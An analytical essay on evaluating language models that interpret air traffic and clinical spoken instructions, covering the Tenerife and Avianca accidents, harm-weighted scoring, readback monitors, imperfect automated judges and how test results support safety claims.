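On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. A KLM aircraft was waiting at one end of the runway while a Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing along it, and low cloud hid both from the tower. The KLM crew asked for their route clearance, which sets the route to fly after take-off but does not give permission to take off. The radio transcript on the US Federal Aviation Administration page *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* shows that the co-pilot read the route back correctly and added that they were "now at take-off".

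These words could mean that the aircraft was in position for take-off or that it was taking off. The controller assumed the first, said "Okay", and told the crew to stand by, but the aircraft had begun to move. Pan Am reported at the same moment that it was still on the runway, and the two transmissions interfered with each other in the KLM cockpit. The controller's reading was natural. When Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first heard the recording together, hardly any of them realised that the aircraft was taking off.

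*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, blames the accident mainly on the KLM captain taking off without clearance, and lists "inadequate language" only as a contributing factor. It calls the controller's "O.K." incorrect but irrelevant, because the take-off had started about six and a half seconds earlier. According to *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977*, the investigators recommended standard phraseology for all normal radio messages and told controllers to keep the phrase "take-off" out of route clearances. That makes a crew less likely to mistake a route clearance for permission to take off.

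The transcript also contains a clarifying question that only partly worked. The tower had told the Pan Am crew to leave the runway at the "third" exit, but the captain thought he had heard "first". The crew asked, and the controller confirmed "third", but the crew still weren't sure which exits he was counting and passed the one he meant.

In the second accident, the crew's words did not convey an emergency. Avianca flight 52, from Bogotá to New York, ran out of fuel on 25 January 1990 and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The crew had asked for "priority" and said they could wait only five more minutes. According to a case study, *Fuel Starvation, Stress, Fatigue and Nonstandard Phraseology (OGHFA SE)*, controllers took this to mean that the flight would then divert to another airport, so they handled it routinely. When investigators asked which words would have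 made them respond immediately to a fuel shortage, controllers named "mayday", "pan, pan, pan" and "emergency", but not "priority".

About ten minutes before the crash, the crew told the tower "we're running out of fuel", according to *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB concluded that the crew had managed their fuel badly and failed to tell controllers that they had an emergency. The majority of its members also named a lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor, and the NTSB recommended an agreed glossary. In a dissent quoted in US Deadly Events' *Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*, board member Christopher Hart argued that the vocabulary was not at fault, because "Mayday" and "Emergency" already existed and the pilots had not used them.

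This disagreement matters when designing a test for a system that listens to the radio. If the designer follows the official vocabulary strictly, the expected label for a request for "priority" will be "routine", and a system that gives this label will pass even though the aircraft may be about to run out of fuel.

### Scoring errors by their consequences

In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models extract the parts of an instruction that matter most. They took 500 instructions from public recordings of American and European air traffic. Five controllers marked the action in each one, such as a climb or a turn, and details such as the call sign and altitude.

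The researchers also asked 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India to rate how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of detail, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then scaled the average ratings and grouped them into a few weights.

| Detail | Average severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Runway | 8.82 | 1.0 |
| Call sign | 8.78 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 0.8 |
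| Condition, such as "after passing RIVER" | 5.10 | 0.5 |
| Radio frequency | 3.90 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.4 |

Let w_i be the weight of detail i, and let m_i be 1 if the model recovers it and 0 if it doesn't. The linear score for an action is the weighted share of its details that the model recovers:

AR-Lin = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i.

The geometric score multiplies the details together instead of adding them, so one serious omission brings the whole score close to zero:

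AR-Geo = exp(Σ w_i ln(ε + m_i) / Σ w_i).

The smoothing constant ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the model misses the action itself, both scores are zero.

Suppose a controller says, "Speedbird one two three, after passing RIVER, climb flight level two five zero." The weights are 1 for the call sign, 0.5 for the condition and 1 for the altitude, for a total of 2.5. A model that recovers the call sign and the condition but misses the altitude has a linear score of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60. In the geometric score, the recovered details add almost nothing to the sum, because ln(1.00001) is close to 0. The missed altitude adds ln(0.00001), or −11.51, so the score is exp(−11.51 / 2.5) = 0.01.

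| What the model misses | AR-Lin | AR-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Condition | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Altitude | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Altitude and condition | 0.40 | 0.001 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 made an equally serious mistake on a real instruction to climb to flight level 340. It attached part of the call sign to the name of a waypoint, so its output no longer showed which aircraft should climb. The output had a linear score of 0.60 and a geometric score of 0.01, but it scored 0.889 on F1, the standard measure, which gives every kind of detail the same weight.

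The next table shows results for five of the eight models in the study, tested without examples or extra training. The last column gives the share of instructions from which the model recovered every action and every required detail.

| Model | F1 | AR-Lin | AR-Geo | Fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41.4% |
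| GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.338 | 25.8% |
| Qwen-plus | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.343 | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.431 | 36.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest F1 of the five but comes third on AR-Geo, so the choice of score can change which model a developer would pick. The researchers ran these models in April 2026 and did not test newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which may do better.

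Training also helped. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.109 on AR-Geo before training, 0.515 after ordinary training, and 0.686 after training that gave more weight to critical details. But the weighted training made three passes through its data and the ordinary training made two, which may explain part of the difference.

### What the gap between the scores means

Chang and colleagues conclude that conventional scores can substantially overestimate a model's reliability. For gpt-5.4, the drop from an F1 of 0.737 to an AR-Geo of 0.541 doesn't establish this by itself, because the two scores have different scales. Weighting details by harm did not cause the drop. AR-Lin also uses the controllers' weights, but at 0.774 it is higher than F1. With equal weights, AR-Geo barely changes, to 0.530.

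The drop comes mainly from giving so little credit to incomplete instructions. If a model recovers each of four details 90 per cent of the time, independently, it recovers 90 per cent of all details but only 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of instructions in full. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. For a controller, the most informative figure in the table is probably the 44.2 per cent of instructions that gpt-5.4 recovered in full.

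The two formulas are also more closely related than they look. For a single action that the model identifies,

AR-Geo ≈ ε^(1 − AR-Lin).

AR-Lin and AR-Geo therefore rank any two outputs for the same one-action instruction in the same order, and their rankings can differ only after averaging over several actions or instructions. Suppose every instruction resembles the Speedbird example. One model is perfect on half of them and misses the altitude on the rest, while another always misses the condition. Both average 0.80 on AR-Lin, but the first scores 0.505 on AR-Geo and the second 0.10. The average harm per instruction is similar by the controllers' severity ratings, at 4.4 for the first model and 5.1 for the second. AR-Geo favours models whose errors fall in few instructions, which does not necessarily minimise harm.

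The score also depends on ε. Chang and colleagues report that varying ε across four orders of magnitude left the scores unchanged at the precision they used, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. In the Speedbird example, missing only the condition gives a score of 0.10 when ε is 0.00001 but 0.25 when it is 0.001.

Better evidence for the method comes from five controllers who rated how well each of 200 model outputs preserved the meaning of the instruction. The correlation with their ratings was 0.68 for AR-Geo, 0.59 for AR-Lin and 0.44 for F1, where 1 is a perfect match. AR-Geo tracks expert opinion best, but much of the variation in the ratings remains unexplained.

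A second check gave a less clear result. Controllers were shown pairs of outputs in which one had a higher F1 but had lost a critical detail, and chose the one they judged safer. AR-Geo matched 76 per cent of their choices and F1 matched 41 per cent. If every pair fits that description, the output that lost the detail always has the higher F1, so the controllers must have chosen it about two times in five. Either they often disagreed with the researchers about which details were critical, or some pairs did not fit the description.

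### One stored annotation for each instruction

Every instruction in the study has one annotation, and the model's text and label must match it exactly. For "turn left heading two eight zero", the annotators marked "turn left" as the action and "heading two eight zero" as its value. If a model labels the whole phrase as the action, a pilot or another program could still read the heading from the output, but the scoring program counts the value as missing. With a call sign of weight 1 and a heading of weight 0.8, AR-Geo falls to 0.006.

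This happened often. Gpt-5.4 kept the number somewhere in the right part of its output for 86 of the 93 instructions with a numerical heading. Chang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend relying on the scores for whole actions instead, but those scores use the same exact matches. When the controllers annotated instructions independently, their agreement on these spans was only 0.84 on an F1 scale, so it is fairer to compare gpt-5.4's 0.737 with 0.84 than with 1.

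Chung found similar faults when testing a speech model that extracts call signs, commands and values. In one item, the reference value was "at one four knots", so the model's "one four knots" counted as wrong. In another, the reference contained "runway one four three", which cannot exist because runway names have at most two digits. The model gave the runway as "one four", but that leaves "three four degrees" as the wind direction, which isn't valid either, so the transcript may be wrong.

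The model got 21 of 56 items entirely right. Chung attributes the errors mainly to the annotations but gives only a few examples, so the 35 failures may also include many real mistakes. Comparing the numbers in an output instead of its exact phrases would remove some false failures. Instructions with more than one reading would still need several annotations, each stored with the harm that would result from acting on it by mistake.

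### Judging how dangerous a readback is

In a second task, Chang and colleagues asked models to judge whether a pilot's readback was correct and, if not, how dangerous the error was. They constructed 1,000 readbacks from real instructions, split evenly among ten kinds. Some changed an altitude, left out a condition or swapped digits in a call sign, while others had only harmless differences, such as an added "uh". Each readback was stored with a risk level of correct, high, critical or extreme.

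GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-plus scored nearly the same on AR-Geo in the extraction task, at 0.338 and 0.343. But GPT-4o-mini understated the risk of 45.9 per cent of the readbacks, and Qwen-plus 4.9 per cent. These percentages include 300 harmless readbacks, whose risk no model could understate. Among the 700 with real errors, the rates were about 66 and 7 per cent.

| Model | Correct risk level | Risk understated | Risk overstated or no usable answer |
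|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5% | 45.9% | 5.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 53.0% | 4.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4% | 3.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with rules and examples | 54.0% | 4.9% | 41.1% |

A model can avoid understating risk by treating almost everything as dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate of understatement in the table, but it was right less than a quarter of the time. Rules and examples cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of understatement to 4.9 per cent, mostly by making it overstate risk instead. This is also risky, because a controller who gets constant false alarms may start to ignore them.

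The stored risk levels also do not show how much the 40 controllers disagreed. For a dropped condition, the researchers stored "high", which half of the controllers chose, while 45 per cent chose a more serious level. They also stored "high" for an error in a less critical value, such as a radio frequency, but 45 per cent of controllers chose that level and 50 per cent chose a more serious one, so in the judgement of half of the controllers the answer key understates this risk.

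Because the researchers constructed the readbacks, they know reliably what is wrong with each one. But real pilots may mumble, interrupt themselves or make several small departures from the standard wording at once. Errors are also much rarer in real readbacks than in this set, where 70 per cent of the readbacks are dangerous. Chang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate error rates in live traffic or to show that a model is ready for use.

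### From written transcripts to radio speech

These tests used written transcripts, but a working system has to understand noisy radio speech. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests of models on 1,000 messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi airport. Its harm-weighted score is simpler, and falls if the model gets the type of action wrong. With accurate transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.69, while GPT-5.1 had the highest share of fully correct outputs, at 42 per cent.

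When speech recognisers supplied the transcripts, GPT-4o-mini's harm-weighted score fell from 0.45 to between 0.01 and 0.07, and its share of fully correct outputs fell from 16 per cent to zero. The fall to zero is surprising because some messages needed little more than a correct action and call sign. The recognisers may have written numbers in a different form from the reference, in which case the scoring would account for some of the failures.

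The weights came from five tower controllers in Beijing, who gave conditions a weight of 0.95, while the larger panel's ratings produced a weight of 0.5. Conditions may matter more on the ground, where many of them specify where an aircraft should stop, so weights from one part of aviation may not apply to another.

Recognisers trained on air traffic speech do better but still make many mistakes. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ATCCaps*, measured a word error rate of 14.85 per cent on one collection and 20.02 per cent on another. They also trained models to decide whether a recording matched a given call sign, where guessing would be right half the time. These models were right about 89 per cent of the time on the first collection and 76 to 77 per cent on the second. Such a mistake could attribute an instruction to the wrong aircraft.

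Chung's speech model had a word error rate of 16.70 per cent. In the separate test of 56 items, its F1 score was 0.955 for call signs, but only 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values such as altitudes. Chung shows that the system can catch the wrong flight level in the recording described earlier, but reports no overall error rate for detecting bad readbacks.

### Systems that monitor readbacks

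Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, measured this more directly. Their system combines a small classifier with a language model that compares the details of an instruction and its readback. It labels each pair correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or, if the exchange isn't a readback, unknown. It categorised 91.05 per cent of 1,140 pairs from Chinese air traffic correctly. It also correctly labelled 91.05 per cent of the 268 incorrect readbacks. It mislabelled the other 24, though it may still have flagged some of them as incomplete.

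Deng and colleagues report that the system also produced a proper correction for 488 of 505 faulty readbacks, or 96.63 per cent. This is easier than it sounds, because the program reuses the controller's instruction with the call sign moved to the end. The test set contains 507 faulty readbacks, and the counts for each type also differ, so the 505 may be the readbacks that the system flagged rather than all the faulty ones.

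The researchers made the faulty readbacks by altering real, correct ones. Trained controllers had transcribed the speech, so the test left out the recognition errors that live radio would add. Chung cites a 2024 study in which people judged readbacks with 95.6 per cent accuracy and an automated system with 59.9 per cent, but differences in the recordings prevent a direct comparison with SCOPE.

Because errors are rare, a monitor would also raise many false alarms for each error it caught. Suppose that one readback in 100 is wrong and that the monitor correctly classifies 91 per cent of right readbacks and 91 per cent of wrong ones. In 10,000 readbacks, it would catch 91 of the 100 errors and raise 891 false alarms, so only about one alert in eleven would be real.

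Even a perfect comparison of values would have missed the danger at Tenerife. The KLM co-pilot left out the call sign but repeated the beacon, flight level, turn and headings correctly. A monitor might have flagged the missing call sign, and SCOPE might have labelled the added words "non-standard". Neither alert would have warned the controller that the aircraft could already be moving. A test for this fault needs readbacks with correct values and an ambiguous added remark. The monitor should pass only if it warns the controller about the dangerous reading, even when the other reading is more likely.

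## From test scores to a claim that a system is safe

A regulator deciding whether to approve a readback monitor, or a hospital deciding whether to approve a ward assistant, needs to know how often the system will do something dangerous in use, and a test score alone isn't enough to determine that.

### What a safety claim has to state

A test can support a safety claim only if the claim specifies what counts as a failure, the maximum failure rate, the confidence level and the conditions of use. For example, the hospital might claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 spoken instructions from nurses on this ward lead the assistant to schedule a dose for a time the nurse did not mean.

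A rule of thumb called the rule of three shows how many tests this takes. If the assistant fails with probability p and the tests are independent, it passes all of n tests with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this probability is just under 5 per cent. An assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would therefore rarely pass 3,000 tests in a row, so passing them all supports the hospital's claim. In general, n tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence.

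Under this rule, one disputed result can decide whether the claim is supported. If it counts as a failure, the limit supported by 3,000 tests rises to about 1 in 630, and the developer would need about 4,700 tests in total to support the original claim. Even an assistant that comfortably meets the claim, failing once in 2,000 instructions, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

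The tests must also be independent and resemble the conditions in the claim. If a developer makes 3,000 instructions by rewording 30, the results are not independent, because one misunderstanding can affect a hundred of them. Instructions from the day shift may not represent the night shift, when "eight" more often means eight in the morning. Testing alone is also an impractical way to demonstrate very low failure rates. Engineers aim for less than one failure in a billion hours for an aircraft's most critical functions. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

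### How an unreliable oracle hides a low failure rate

The rule of three assumes that the oracle judges every output correctly. Suppose instead that it misses a share m of the real failures and rejects a share f of the correct outputs. The share of tests that it reports as failures is then

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If p = 0.001, m = 0.1 and f = 0.02, the two terms are 0.0009 and 0.01998, so q is about 0.021. The reported failure rate is about 21 times the true rate, and 96 per cent of the reported failures are false alarms. The table shows the expected results of 3,000 tests of a system whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The last row uses the error rates that Datacurve estimated for the tests in SWE-bench Pro.

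| Real failures missed (m) | Correct outputs rejected (f) | Reported failures | Share that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 6 | 53% |
| 10% | 2% | 63 | 96% |
| 8.5% | 24% | 722 | 99.6% |

With f at 2 per cent, even an assistant that never failed would have about 60 reported failures, so no system could produce the clean run that the rule of three requires. Ten times as many tests would produce ten times as many reports, and 96 per cent of them would still be false alarms.

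### Correcting for the oracle's errors

A tester who knows m and f can work backwards from the reported rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the equation above for p, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the example, this is 0.00088 / 0.88 = 0.001, the true rate. But the result depends heavily on f. If the tester believes f is 0.019 instead of 0.020, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.0021, more than twice the true rate. If the tester believes f is 0.021, the result is negative. More tests make q more precise, but they don't correct a mistaken value of f.

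*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a human-labelled calibration set, and proposes a way to divide the labelling that narrows the confidence interval. This works well for comparing systems that fail often, but measuring a failure rate near 1 in 1,000 takes a great deal of labelling. To measure an f of 2 per cent to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 75,000 correct outputs, which is far more work than checking the original 3,000 directly.

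*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. If m = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the denominator is 0.18, so any error in q grows more than fivefold. The paper also notes that reusing one calibration set for several systems assumes that the judge behaves the same way with all of them. A hospital that replaces its assistant's model may therefore need to recalibrate the judge.

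*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case in which the correction failed completely. An automated judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations with agents that carry out transactions, while human reviewers confirmed 23. When q is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever values the tester chooses for m and f. The judge had found roughly a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. If it also caught a fifth of individual defects and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 1 per cent would mean a true rate of about 5 per cent. The paper offers such figures only as a rough illustration, because it counted patterns of defects, while the formula needs counts of single turns of conversation.

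The easiest way to remove false alarms is to have people recheck every reported failure. In the example, they would look at 63 outputs and find that about 3 had really failed. But this doesn't find the failures the oracle missed, which are among the thousands of outputs that nobody rechecks.

Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, studied those missed failures and found that imperfect detection does not necessarily prevent testers from supporting claims of the very low failure rates that critical systems need. But it limits how confident testers can be, unless they make strong assumptions about the oracle that are unlikely to hold in practice. In the ward example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the annotators systematically mistook which "eight" the nurses meant, and the assistant makes the same mistake. It would then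 pass every test on those instructions, so no number of passes can rule out the mistake.

### Deciding which readings count

Reviewers can settle a reported failure by rechecking it only if they know what counts as a failure. The formulas above also depend on knowing this, since m and f are rates of departure from a true label. Suppose that 180 of the 3,000 instructions, or 6 per cent, are ambiguous in the same way as "Give the second dose at eight", and that the assistant always chooses the evening and makes no other errors.

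| Rule for the ambiguous instructions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: right under at least one reading | 0 | 0% |
| Right if the nurse meant it, and half meant the morning | 90 | 3% |
| Strict: right under every reading | 180 | 6% |

The claim allows a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, and the choice of rule alone changes the result by up to 6 percentage points. The assistant passes easily under the lenient rule and fails by a wide margin under the other two. Testing thirty thousand instructions would give the same three percentages. The hospital's claim is about what the nurse meant, so only the middle rule tests it, and applying that rule requires a record of what each nurse intended.

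### What aviation rules ask for

Aviation regulators have begun to address these problems, though their AI rules are unfinished. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation regulations, according to *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale. A related industry standard from EUROCAE and SAE was still a draft in October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

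Under the proposals, developers must define the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will work, and show that their test data represent it. According to agency statements in Halldale, a system may not keep learning during operation, so the version in service is the one that passed the tests. The agency also plans initial limits on how critical a function an AI system may perform. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they labelled their data and whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper does not mention ambiguous input.

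EASA's 2024 guidance for machine learning is more specific about speech. It distinguishes misunderstanding, where a listener fails to recover the literal meaning of a message, from misinterpretation, where the listener fills in missing details in a way the speaker did not intend. By this definition, an assistant that hears "at eight" correctly but schedules something for the wrong eight o'clock has misinterpreted the nurse.

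Under the guidance, systems should acknowledge what the user intends and make their own misinterpretations easy to detect. They should also check for signs that the user has misinterpreted something, such as repeated requests or a correction soon after an action, and resolve the problem by asking a question, adding context or showing the information on a screen. These objectives describe features but set no maximum rate of misinterpretation, so a developer could supply a system that asks questions without showing that it asks often enough.

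EASA tells developers to look for annotation errors in reference data and to pay special attention to labels that serve as "ground truth". Its list of errors covers faulty sensors, poor sampling and mistakes by annotators, but not items on which competent annotators differ for good reasons. A developer who follows the list could treat every disagreement as a mistake to correct, and so remove the evidence that an instruction was ambiguous.

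It is also unclear how far this guidance will apply to large language models. The 2024 document covers only machine learning and deep learning. It classes language models among combinations of techniques, which it leaves to later issues. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue for comment. The announcement named reinforcement learning and symbolic AI among the additions, but not language models.

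### Ambiguity in the standards themselves

Safety standards are written mostly in ordinary language, so developers and assessors can interpret them differently too. Several railway standards contain ambiguous clauses, and companies have had problems validating products against them. If a product complies with an ambiguous standard but is unsafe, responsibility may rest partly with the standard, and not only with the developer and the assessor.

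Suppose a hospital standard reads, "The assistant shall alert the nurse and withhold the dose if she has not confirmed it." This could mean that the assistant must alert the nurse before every dose, or only before unconfirmed ones. If a developer builds the second version and an assessor expects the first, they will disagree about whether the assistant complies, even if they agree about everything it did.

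One objective in EASA's guidance has a similar weakness. It requires "an indication of acknowledgement of the user's intentions". An assistant could meet this wording by answering "OK", just as the Tenerife controller's "Okay" acknowledged a message he had misunderstood. The accompanying notes say that users should be able to detect erroneous interpretations easily, which suggests a stronger requirement, but an assessor who relied on the objective alone might miss this.

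Software can flag phrases in a standard that may be ambiguous, but people still have to decide what each clause should require. A standards body could publish test cases with each clause, including one that passes under one interpretation and fails under another.

### Making the claim testable

Developers can avoid some of these disputes by changing the system or narrowing the claim. They might restrict what users may say, require confirmation before an irreversible action, define forbidden outputs instead of correct ones, or report disputed items separately.

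Restricting the language removes ambiguity before it reaches the system. EASA describes a "spoken procedural language" with a fixed word order, in which each message names a parameter and its value and allows a clear acknowledgement. On the ward, nurses would have to say "second dose, time two zero zero zero", and the assistant would reject "at eight". Each permitted instruction then has one correct output, which a developer can store without guessing. But users have to remember the commands and their order, and they lose the flexibility of ordinary speech.

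People also abandon restricted language when they are tired or frightened, as the Avianca crew did when they asked for "priority". If the tests contain only permitted phrases, the claim doesn't cover those moments. Suppose nurses depart from the rules in 2 per cent of instructions, and the assistant acts wrongly on a tenth of these instead of rejecting them. That alone is a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, twice the hospital's limit, and tests containing only permitted phrases would not reveal it. Developers should therefore test how reliably the system rejects phrases that aren't permitted.

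**Confirmation** is meant to catch the system's misreadings before they have consequences. The assistant might display "Second dose: today, 20:00" and wait for the nurse to press a button. A program can check that the assistant never schedules a dose without this step, and the check does not depend on what the nurse meant. The display has to state the assistant's interpretation, because repeating "at eight" would not let the nurse see whether the assistant had misread the instruction.

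Having a nurse confirm every instruction slows down even the clear ones, and is useless where an action can't wait. It also makes safety depend partly on the nurse. If the assistant misreads 3 per cent of instructions and nurses overlook one wrong time in 20, then 0.15 per cent of doses still go wrong. To meet the limit of 0.1 per cent, nurses could overlook no more than one in 30, and someone who confirms hundreds of correct times may stop reading them. EASA warns that users may trust a system too much and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Only a trial with working nurses can measure how many errors they catch.

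Checking outputs is much easier if the hospital lists **forbidden outputs**, which would be wrong under every reading, instead of deciding which time is correct. For this drug, the hospital might forbid a second dose within six hours of the first, a total above the daily maximum, and any dose for a patient the assistant has not identified. A program can check these limits against the chart with almost no errors, so m and f are close to zero and the rule of three works again. If 3,000 representative instructions produce no forbidden output, the hospital can claim that the rate of forbidden outputs is below 1 in 1,000. The same program can block forbidden outputs when the assistant is in use.

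Formal verification also suits this kind of requirement. As Casadio and colleagues explain, a verifier searches a region of inputs for one that leads to an output in a given set. If that set contains the forbidden outputs and the verifier proves that no such input exists, the requirement holds for the whole region. Sentences with other meanings in the region matter less here, because an overdose is wrong whatever the nurse said. But the proof would cover only a small component, not a large language model.

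Experts have to think of the dangerous outputs in advance, and their limits may block a treatment that a doctor has good reason to order. A more basic objection is that a useless assistant that never schedules anything obeys every prohibition, so the hospital also needs a minimum for the work it completes. The limits do not settle the meaning of "eight" either. The first dose was at noon, so 8 pm and 8 am both respect the six-hour rule, and the assistant can choose the wrong one every time. The hospital can claim only that the assistant avoids the listed dangers, not that it does what nurses mean. The method also fails if the list uses vague words such as "harmful", because people would again have to judge each output.

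**Separate reporting** leaves the system unchanged and reports its results on clear and unclear instructions separately. Of the 3,000 instructions, 2,820 are clear. If the assistant fails on none of these, the hospital can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 940 for clear instructions. For the other 180, the hospital reports how often the assistant asked for clarification, how often it acted, and what the nurses meant where anyone recorded it. Experts must sort the instructions, and the resulting claim is harder to use because a nurse doesn't know in advance which of her instructions a panel would call clear.

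Developers also have an incentive to call an item disputed after their system gets it wrong. Having independent people sort the instructions before anyone sees the outputs prevents this. Even then, a good result on the clear instructions is weak evidence of overall safety. If the assistant could be wrong on all 180 disputed instructions, the upper limit on the error rate for the whole ward is about 6.1 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the disputed instructions, which the main figure excludes.
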